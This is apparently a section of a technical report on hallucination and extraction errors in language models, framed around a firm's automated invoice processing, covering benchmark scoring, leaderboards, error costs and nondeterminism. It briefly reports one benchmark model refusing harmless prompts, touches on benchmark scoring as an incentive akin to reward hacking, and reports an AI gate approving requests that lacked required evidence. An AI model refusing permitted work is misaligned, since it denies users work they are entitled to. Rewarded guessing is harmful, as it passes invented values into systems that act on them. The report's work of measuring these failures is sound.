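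### Whether scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining, however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose and adjust models by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

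The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of a guess is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $p>t$. For $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, so abstaining is better.

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss questions that a model answers from learned knowledge, but they note that the same scoring rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer. The missing order number is slightly different because "not stated" is the right answer for that field, so a benchmark that included such fields and scored them properly would already reward it. The argument applies to invoices only if models carry over a habit of answering that they learned from other tests. The training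 results above make this plausible, since Llama answered nearly every unanswerable question after training that rewarded only answers, but they don't show that this is why released models answer when they shouldn't. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the original analysis also does not separate the incentive to answer from a lack of knowledge.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in a published reply, *Incentives or Ontology?*, that the cause is the design of language models. They say a model must always produce another token and has no internal representation of what it knows, so better scoring can't teach it when to abstain. They favour an external checker that blocks unsupported claims, and offer one of their own.

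Ackermann and Emanuilov's first point is weak, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Their second is more serious for questions about the world. But whether an invoice contains an order number depends on the text in the prompt, and models can learn to respond to that text. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on paired texts, the share of single-passage pairs it got right rose from 39.5% to 75.3%. It still failed on about a quarter of the pairs, so an external check would be useful even if Ackermann and Emanuilov are wrong about the cause.

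### Permitting "not stated" and counting both errors

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the proposal to state the penalty for wrong answers, using twelve versions of four small open models and trivia questions without documents. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording of the permitted reply mattered far more than the stated penalty. The added line also made the models too cautious, since they answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer. Larger models may respond better. Moon notes that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although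 at 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored higher by never answering.

For the invoice, the order-number field should accept either a number or the exact text "not stated". The other fields need the same option, because any of them could be missing from the next invoice. This easy change could make a large difference for a model like GPT-5.5, but the *PhantomFill* results show that some models will ignore the option.

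The firm can test its model by taking 100 invoices that have an order number and making a copy of each without it. It should choose invoices from many suppliers and delete the number everywhere it appears, including in any payment reference. Some copies should keep similar entries, such as a delivery-note number. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when the text contained misleading evidence.

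Ferguson and colleagues score an invented value as a hallucination and a missing one as an omission. Separate counts let the firm weigh one error against the other. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 invoices have no order number, and that the model over-answers on 30% of those and over-abstains on 5% of the rest. It will invent 60 numbers and miss 40 real ones. If a stricter prompt changes the rates to 10% and 15%, the model will invent only 20 but miss 120, so total errors rise from 100 to 140. The stricter prompt is still better if an invented number costs the firm more than twice as much as a missed one.

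## How often current models make these errors

Published error rates for tasks where the prompt contains the answer range from about 2% to 100%. Some models are better than others, but much of the variation comes from what the testers counted. Suppose the firm runs 100 invoices through a model that returns five fields for each, and 10 of the 500 values are wrong, spread over eight invoices. The error rate is 2% per field and 8% per invoice. If a second run makes errors on two other invoices, 10% of the invoices have failed at least once. If the firm picked these invoices because an older model had trouble with them, none of the three figures predicts the rate on ordinary invoices.

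A model has different hallucination rates for summaries of long articles, fields in a form and word counts, and each rate depends on the prompt and on who or what grades the output.

### Summaries

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries are unfaithful. The current leaderboard, from late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are simple, such as a news article on panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as a manual on how an electronic device starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which prevents developers from training on them but also means outsiders can't check the results.

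The prompt tells the model to summarize the passage using only the information in it, to infer nothing, and to stay under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detector, a model called HHEM, then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A summary with a score below 0.5 counts as hallucinated:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{summaries that score below }0.5}{\text{articles the model summarized}}$$

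This fraction excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarize difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any that had summarized fewer than 95% of the articles.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3% of summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released and which was far better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. The launch figures show that a model can be stronger in general and still write less faithful summaries. All of these models are now at least a year old, and their scores don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 hallucinates.

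Vectara does not explain why the reasoning models did badly. Its ban on inference may be part of the reason. A conclusion that follows from the article is faithful by the definition used here, but it breaks Vectara's rule. Models that reason more may draw more such conclusions, but the leaderboard does not count valid inferences separately from inventions.

The figures are also rates per summary, which makes them look worse than rates per statement. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong statement is enough to fail it. The chance of failure is

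$$1-(1-0.005)^{20}\approx 9.5\%$$

At the same rate per statement, an answer with only five fields would contain an error 2.5% of the time.

### How far to trust the detector

An automatic detector makes errors of its own. Let $r$ be the true share of hallucinated summaries, $a$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $b$ the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. The leaderboard would then report

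$$\text{measured rate}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

With $a=80\%$ and $b=5\%$, a model that hallucinates in 3% of its summaries would get a measured rate of 7.3%, and about two thirds of the flagged summaries would be faithful. A model with a true rate of 13% would get a measured rate of 14.8%. The models would be ranked correctly, but the first model's rate would appear to be about half the second's when it is less than a quarter. False alarms inflate the measured rate most for the best models, because nearly all of their summaries are faithful and so can be wrongly flagged.

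These values of $a$ and $b$ are invented. Bao and colleagues compared real detectors with human judgments on *FaithBench* and found accuracies near 50%. The test is hard because it contains only summaries on which detectors had disagreed, and obvious hallucinations are much easier to catch. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points between models.

Researchers at Vectara cite the limits of existing detectors as their reason for building FaithJudge, an automated judge that receives examples of human-annotated hallucinations before it grades anything (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). They report that the examples substantially improve automated grading. FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which covers summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data. Among a selection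 of 2025 models, hallucination rates on it ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. These rates can't be compared with those on the other leaderboard because the tasks and the grader are both different.

*FACTS Grounding*, a Google DeepMind benchmark in which models answer requests about long documents, also uses language models as judges. The judges first disqualify any response that doesn't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports the rest. A model that declines a request loses a point, while on Vectara's leaderboard a refusal doesn't affect its hallucination rate. The same answers could therefore score quite differently on the two benchmarks.

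### Extraction: wrong form and wrong value

Extracting fields from documents is much closer to the invoice task than summarizing is, and it is easier to grade because each field has a recorded correct value. However, some benchmarks combine unparseable outputs and wrong values in one score, which can badly mislead readers about how well models read.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are both called *ExtractBench*. The earlier one, which Ferguson and colleagues published in February, is the set of 35 PDFs and 12,867 values mentioned above. They gave six models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each PDF together with its schema. They first checked whether the output had the required form and then scored the fields, counting every field of an invalid output as wrong. These are the averages over the six models:

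| Documents | Fields in the schema | Outputs in valid form | Fields right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 12 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0% | 0% |

No model produced a valid output for the financial reports. Each report requires about 24,400 tokens of structured data, and one misplaced character makes the whole output invalid. Across the benchmark, 103 of the 210 attempts were invalid. In 41 of them the model returned nothing, and in 31 it left a stray comma before a closing bracket. In another 20, Anthropic's interface rejected credit agreements because they exceeded its 100-page limit for PDFs. Most of the rest broke off before the end. We can't tell from these failures whether the models read the documents correctly.

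The paper's overall score, 4.6% of fields right, therefore mostly reflects errors in format. The 369-field schema supplies 84% of all the fields scored, and all of them counted as wrong. Without that schema, the score is 28.0%. Within valid outputs, the models got 72.9% of the fields right, although Ferguson and colleagues note that these were probably the easier documents. In the sports results, where records are nested several levels deep, the scoring also penalized differences in how a model arranged a list, even when most of the individual values were correct.

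The credit agreements are the most useful row for the invoice. They have a short list of fields, and each of the four models that could open them returned all ten in valid form. These models got between 80.8% and 86.9% of the fields right, from contracts that averaged 137 pages. An error rate of 13% to 19% is high for a payment system, but finding an interest rate in a long contract is harder than finding a total on one page, and all six models now have successors.

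Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) published the other *ExtractBench* in July. They work for LlamaIndex, a company that sells document-extraction software, and their benchmark is larger, with 370 documents, 4,869 pages and 67 types of document. They count a value as right only if it matches the answer key exactly, after small adjustments such as converting dates to a common format. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of returned values that are right, with recall $R$, the share of expected values that the system found:

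$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system that returns the first half of a long list without a mistake has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Results for five of the fourteen systems were:

| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages | Supply-chain and other transactional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 87.9% | 27.9% | 98.2% |
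| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% | 99.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 78.9% | 95.9% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered in a single call, while Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, which can open the document repeatedly, write small programs to read it and revise their output. LlamaExtract is LlamaIndex's own product, and LlamaIndex almost certainly gained some advantage by choosing the documents, the scoring and the competitors. The answer key may also be biased, because when nobody had labelled a real document by hand, a value on which several extraction systems agreed became the candidate answer. A mistake that all of them made could therefore have entered the key.

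Scores fall on long documents mainly because systems drop whole records; they seldom misread the ones they return. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every model that answered in one call scored below 10%, while Claude Code reached 87.8%. A supplier's one-page invoice gives a model little chance to stop early. The results in the last column are the closest to the firm's task, and even the cheap Gemini model did well there. But a score of 98.2% could still leave errors on more than 2% of invoices. If each of five fields is right 98.2% of the time, and errors are independent, all five are right on 91% of invoices.

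### When enforcing the form changes the errors

Software can prevent most errors of form by blocking any token that would break the schema while the model writes. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, measured what this does to the values. They tested 22 open models, along with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 artificial emails such as sick notes, support requests and reminders about borrowed equipment. In one condition the prompt described the schema and gave an example. In another, the software also enforced the schema. These are the totals over all the models:

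| | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated unusable outputs, but wrong or extra entries rose by 46%. Some of that increase must have occurred because about 1,600 more outputs could be parsed and therefore checked for wrong values. That doesn't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-R1 14B had produced only one unusable output without enforcement, and its completely correct outputs still fell from 433 to 364.

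The number of wrong values overstates the errors, though, because the graders compared text character by character. That is the correct rule for an amount or an order number, but fields such as the description of a computer fault have no single correct wording, so a reasonable paraphrase would count as a mistake. This may also be why GPT-4o got only 52% of the emails completely right despite scoring 0.96 out of 1 on fields, where near matches earn partial credit.

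Schema enforcement did not guarantee even the right form in the February *ExtractBench*. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their tests with the developers' own enforcement features, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% because the services rejected some schemas as too complicated. All three developers' services rejected the résumé schema. A schema with five plain fields should not run into this problem.

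*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, on 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills. The bills followed six templates modelled on those of real suppliers, with 51 to 75 fields each. Gemini's F1 was 78.4% when the prompt contained only instructions and field descriptions, and 97.6% when it also included three worked examples. The second score was measured on bills from the three templates that the examples did not use. In a separate experiment, 19 combinations of temperature and related sampling settings changed the score by less than 0.6 points.

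So the same model, reading the same kind of document, can have an error rate near 20% or near 2%, depending on the prompt. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better reading, because examples also show a model which format goes in which field. The answer key treats some formats as separate fields, so "12 de enero de 2021" and "12/01/2021" are different entries for one date. Gómez and Sánchez leave separating format errors from hallucinations to later work, but they suspect Mistral-small of inventing values. With one worked example, it had a recall of 100% but a precision of 90.3%, which is consistent with filling in fields the bill doesn't contain. Misread or badly formatted values may also explain part of that gap.

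### Being right once and being right every time

All of the rates so far describe a single attempt at each task. Two other measures describe repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

With $p=90\%$ and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. A mathematician who wants one good proof out of four tries cares about pass@4. The payment program acts on every output it receives, so pass^4 is the better measure for the firm.

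The average success rate alone does not determine pass^k for a set of tasks. If a model always reads one invoice correctly and always misreads another, its average and its pass^4 are both 50%. If it reads each invoice correctly half the time, its average is still 50%, but its pass^4 is about 6%. Telling these cases apart requires running every task several times.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this in November with 18 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as sorting a list, editing a string of letters or counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four, made up of one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every prompt six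 times, without tools. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the estimates for four attempts are

$$\text{pass@}4=1-\binom{6-c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},\qquad \text{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer out of six leaves pass@4 at 100% and cuts pass^4 to 33%, since only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one. Kelly and colleagues also calculate a stricter family score, the probability that a model gets all four attempts right on all four prompts in a family. Six of the models scored as follows:

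| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All four, on all four prompts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

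If GPT-6.2 Astra gets a prompt right once, it almost always gets it right again. The three cheaper models at the bottom are much less consistent, and a firm might choose models like these for a large volume of simple documents. Small differences in the first column become much larger in the last, because a single failure among 16 attempts fails the family. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on the family score. A few of its failures are refusals of harmless prompts. Without them, its family score would be 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

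### What went wrong on the elementary tasks

These percentages come from prompts selected for difficulty, so they don't estimate how often models fail at everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were complete, so the selection did not target their weaknesses, but it still removed everything that earlier models found easy. People who tried the original prompts in the final set, without a calculator or other aids, answered 90.8% correctly.

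About 73% of the wrong answers were also errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. The 57 families without images are closer to the firm's task, since its software sends the model the invoice as text. On these, the nine best models had family scores between 83% and 97%, compared with 64% to 89% on the families with images. If the firm sent scanned pages instead, the scores on families with images would be more relevant, although some of those images, such as a picture of coloured neon letters, are more unusual than an invoice.

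On average, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Changing the wording slightly could also change the result. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. A model's success on one supplier's layout is therefore weaker evidence about a similar layout than one might expect.

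Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon's labels matched in 84% of cases. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. Earlier models made the same error on the altered chameleon puzzle, and newer models still make it. The 8% share is weak evidence of how often the error occurs with invoices, because it depends on how many altered riddles the benchmark contains.

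Another 132 failures were slips in simple text procedures, nearly all by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A model processing an invoice could make the same mistake if it identified €1,480.00 correctly in its reasoning and then wrote 1840.00 in the field.

How long a model reasons makes a large difference on text but very little on images. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had a family score of 98.3% at the highest effort setting and 57.2% at the low setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. These tasks have several small steps, and copying a printed total may need much less reasoning. Still, a firm that turns the effort down to save money can't assume that a published score applies to the setting it uses.

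Earlier models showed the same general pattern. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed questions with ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys from popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed on some elementary maths problems. Before that, it was easy to blame the last few per cent of errors on the benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues checked for the same problem by having a second model review the failed answers, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

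### Estimating the rate for one's own documents

None of these tests used the firm's suppliers, its prompt or its correctness criterion, and the electricity bills show how much a prompt alone can matter. To learn its own rate, the firm has to pick invoices at random, have a person write down the right values and compare them with the model's output. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the true error rate per invoice is $q$, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ invoices is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

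$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model processes 100 invoices without an error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes 300 error-free invoices, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Errors should be counted separately for each field, because an average can hide a weak one. Every open model on *PFaithBench* over-answered at least 12% of the time. If few invoices in the sample lack an order number, a model can get almost everything right and still be unreliable on those that do. Testing 600 different invoices would give a much better estimate of the error rate than running the same 100 invoices six times, because an invoice that the model always or never misreads adds nothing new after the first run. Repeated runs do show how much the output varies.

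## Why the errors cost more in automated workflows

The harm an error causes depends on how long it goes unnoticed and what other software does with it in the meantime, so the error rate alone doesn't determine the total harm. A person who reads a wrong total in a chat window may lose a few seconds, but if software acts on the same total, the mistake may cost €360 and take up several hours of somebody's time.

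### From a wrong total to a wrong payment

Suppose the model returns the invoice's previous balance, 1840.00, as the total due. The firm's software checks that the field is there, that it holds a number with two decimal places, and that the number is below the limit for automatic payment. The output passes, and the payment program transfers €1,840.00. This is a silent error, a wrong output that raises no alarm because it has the expected form. A truncated output would have done less harm because the software would have rejected it.

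The accounting program uses the same output. It records a bill of €1,840.00 and, at the invoice's VAT rate of 18%, calculates that €280.68 of this is VAT. The correct figure is €225.76, so the firm's next tax return claims back €54.92 too much. At the end of the month, the firm compares its bank statement with its ledger, and the two match because both contain the same wrong amount. The supplier may be the first to notice the error. If it lists the extra €360 as a credit on its next invoice, the model could mistake that amount for the total.

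A chat user who asks how much they owe may catch a wrong answer because they have the invoice open, remember paying €1,840.00 last month, or think the figure is too high for what they ordered. They can easily ask again, though they may also believe the answer and pay the wrong amount. The payment program can detect that an amount matches an earlier payment only if somebody has written code to compare them.

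*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the AI agents that banks use into five tiers, partly by who or what takes over when the agent can't continue. In the lowest tier, the AI only makes suggestions and a person does the work. In the middle tier, a person approves every material action. In the highest, nobody approves actions beforehand, so software has to block any action outside set limits. The firm's workflow is as autonomous as the highest tier, but such limits would not block this payment, since €1,840.00 is an ordinary amount for a known supplier.

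### Wrong amounts and diagnoses in real records

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs had to review all its contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a script in which a language model read the first 10,000 characters of each contract and extracted details such as its total value. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported that the model put around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. In others the script had given it an outdated version of the contract, so its answer may have been correct for that version.

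The script then ran a second pass, in which the model judged whether the department could cancel each contract. For one contract, the model had returned "not found" in every field but still marked it for cancellation because it assumed the contract covered administrative services. The contract actually covered maintenance of the lifts that staff use to move patients. Abstaining helps little if the next step proceeds anyway. Lavingia told ProPublica that he knew other people would vet the list before any final decision, and that the department's staff later corrected the wrong amounts.

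Human review did not prevent an error at a London doctors' practice that used a tool called Annie to draft summaries of incoming medical documents. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a patient in his twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. A summary from about that time did not mention tonsillitis but listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina. According to a health service representative, the reviewer spotted the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry.

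Nolan checked the summary against the patient's other medical records, which contradicted it but didn't show what was in the document Annie had processed. The summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City", which looks like placeholder text, so a test document may have entered the system by mistake.

It is also unclear what caused some errors by AI scribes, which write medical notes from the consultations they hear. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, warned in August 2026 that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and a different summary left out an instruction to seek a repeat prescription. Patients were often the ones who noticed. These are individual reports, so they don't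 give an error rate. The software may also have misheard the drug's name before any language model wrote the note.

### How long errors stay hidden

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one AI personal assistant for eight weeks to find out how failures stay hidden. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user messages such as daily digests. Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person discovered about 70% of the failures by noticing something odd in the output.

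Four of the incidents involved fabricated content. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake stored the error messages where the software normally kept material for the model to search for common themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it out as a routine digest. There was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most important repair was a single instruction that kept error messages out of the data.

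In two of the other three cases, the surrounding software had also put misleading or unlabelled material into the prompt. In the third, a call to the model failed and ordinary code presented leftover headings as a finished review. The invented crisis is still a contextual hallucination by this report's definition, because a few error messages aren't evidence of a crisis, but the fault began outside the model. The invoice error could begin outside the model too. If the program that converts the PDF to text drops the line with the total, the previous balance may be the most plausible amount left, and the firm would blame the model for the conversion error.

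Wu's figures describe one system with an unusually attentive operator, and Claude helped write both the incident reports and the paper. The tests did poorly partly because Wu included only silent failures, which excluded any that a test had caught. The 60-day failure was a broken backup, unrelated to a model's output. The study is better evidence of how such errors escape notice than of how often they occur.

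### What a small error rate adds up to

A full invoice record, with dates, bank details and a few line items, can easily have 20 fields. If each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 9.5% of invoices contain at least one error, the same share as for summaries with 20 statements. Out of 10,000 invoices, that is about 954. The expected cost of the errors that get through is

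$$\text{cost}=N\times a\times u\times c$$

where $N$ is the number of invoices, $a$ the share with an error, $u$ the share of those errors that nobody detects in time, and $c$ the average cost of each undetected one. If people catch 80% of the affected invoices and each of the others costs €100, the total is $10{,}000\times 0.0954\times 0.2\times 100$, or about €19,000. If the firm removes the people and its software catches only 10%, the total rises to about €86,000, although the model is no less accurate than before.

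The formula leaves out the cost of correcting the errors that people catch, which is mostly staff time. The average $c$ can also hide a rare, expensive error that a firm would want to know about in advance. For example, if 99 errors cost €10 each and one costs €9,010, the average is €100.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random. At a rate of 0.5%, the 200,000 fields contain about 1,000 errors. If the model instead gets ten fields wrong whenever it misreads a page, the same 1,000 errors affect only 100 invoices. The cost then falls by about 90%, provided each affected invoice costs the same to correct. People are also more likely to notice an output with ten mistakes.

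Errors that cluster by supplier are more dangerous. Suppose all 1,000 errors are wrong payment terms for a few suppliers with unusual terms, and there is a 20% chance that nobody notices the pattern. The average number of undetected errors is 200, close to the 191 expected with independent errors. But with independent errors the number will nearly always be between about 160 and 220, while with these clustered errors it is either 0 or 1,000. At €100 per undetected error, the firm loses €20,000 on average and has a one-in-five chance of losing €100,000.

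Such clusters are likely if some feature of a document causes the error. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested workflows on the same documents in different file formats and found that errors caused by a format recur when the workflow runs again. Converting the documents to a more reliable format first reduced these errors by 18% to 49%, depending on the measure.

Such errors build up for as long as their cause stays hidden. In Wu's study, causes stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. If the firm processes 10,000 invoices a month around the clock, about 17 with errors will have gone through after 13 hours, and about 1,900 after 60 days.

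### When one output becomes the next prompt

A model's output can also become part of another prompt, as when one step extracts an invoice's details, a second assigns the expense to a budget and a third writes the monthly report. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$ when the earlier ones have succeeded, and no step repairs an earlier error, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is $p^n$:

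| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |

Only steps that can introduce new errors count towards $n$. The payment program adds no error of its own when it transfers €1,840.00, because it correctly uses the amount it received.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of decay by having 19 models edit real documents and then undo each edit. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the original served as the answer key. After ten round trips, or 20 steps, the three best models had lost 25% of the content on average.

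Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. Losing the same share each time would have left it at 72%, so the simple formula was too pessimistic here, possibly because later edits sometimes damaged passages that were already wrong. The score after one round trip also poorly predicted the final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored 91.5% and 91.1% after the first round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after the tenth.

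All of these models now have successors, and rewriting whole documents gives a model far more chances to make mistakes than reading five fields does. The more relevant finding for the firm is that the damage was easy to miss, because the edited files still looked like ledgers or recipes.

### Repeatable answers and correct answers

A summary can be awkwardly worded and still be useful, but the correctness criterion allows only one value for each invoice field. A total that is wrong by ten cents costs the firm less than one that is wrong by €360, though either error makes its books wrong. An almost correct order number is useless, because 4417 and 4471 may be orders for entirely different goods.

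Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a 2025 test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

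The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is.

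When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. A firm that runs an open model can accept slower output in exchange for identical answers, but a customer of a commercial service has to rely on the provider to do so.

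Short answers on clear documents should vary much less than a biography does, partly because they have fewer points at which they can diverge. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these small numerical differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but can matter a lot for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A firm will get the same total every time if the model gives "480" a probability near 1, but if "480" and "840" are almost equally likely, the load on the provider's computers could determine which amount the firm pays.

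Measurements of other models at temperature 0 differ widely. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. On financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that two small models always gave the same output when rerun, while GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time.

Such figures also depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the example of a model that returns one label with a probability of 90% and another with 10%. The chance that $k$ runs all agree is

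$$0.9^k+0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. In the experiments, agents had to decide what to do about 50 invented compliance alerts. Gemini Flash made the same decision in all three runs for 68% of the alerts, and GPT-OSS 20B in all eight runs for 86%.

A model that makes the same decision every time can still be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study, tested two AI gates, which are models that decide whether another model's proposed action may go ahead. Each gate judged 108 invented banking situations three times, and written rules determined the right decision. One gate was consistent 98.7% of the time but matched the rules in only 54.5% of its decisions. In 46 of the 105 situations where it gave three usable answers, it was wrong all three times. The other gate was consistent less often, 93.1% of the time, but matched the rules in 82.6% of its decisions.

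Some of these errors were harmless, such as confusing "block" with "send for review", since both stop the action. But the more repeatable gate also approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence. In a separate test, a small model had to compare two financial records and escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. When the difference was 2,000 cents, it chose the milder response, "investigate", in all three runs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's top-scoring answer is wrong and 15 random samples all match it.

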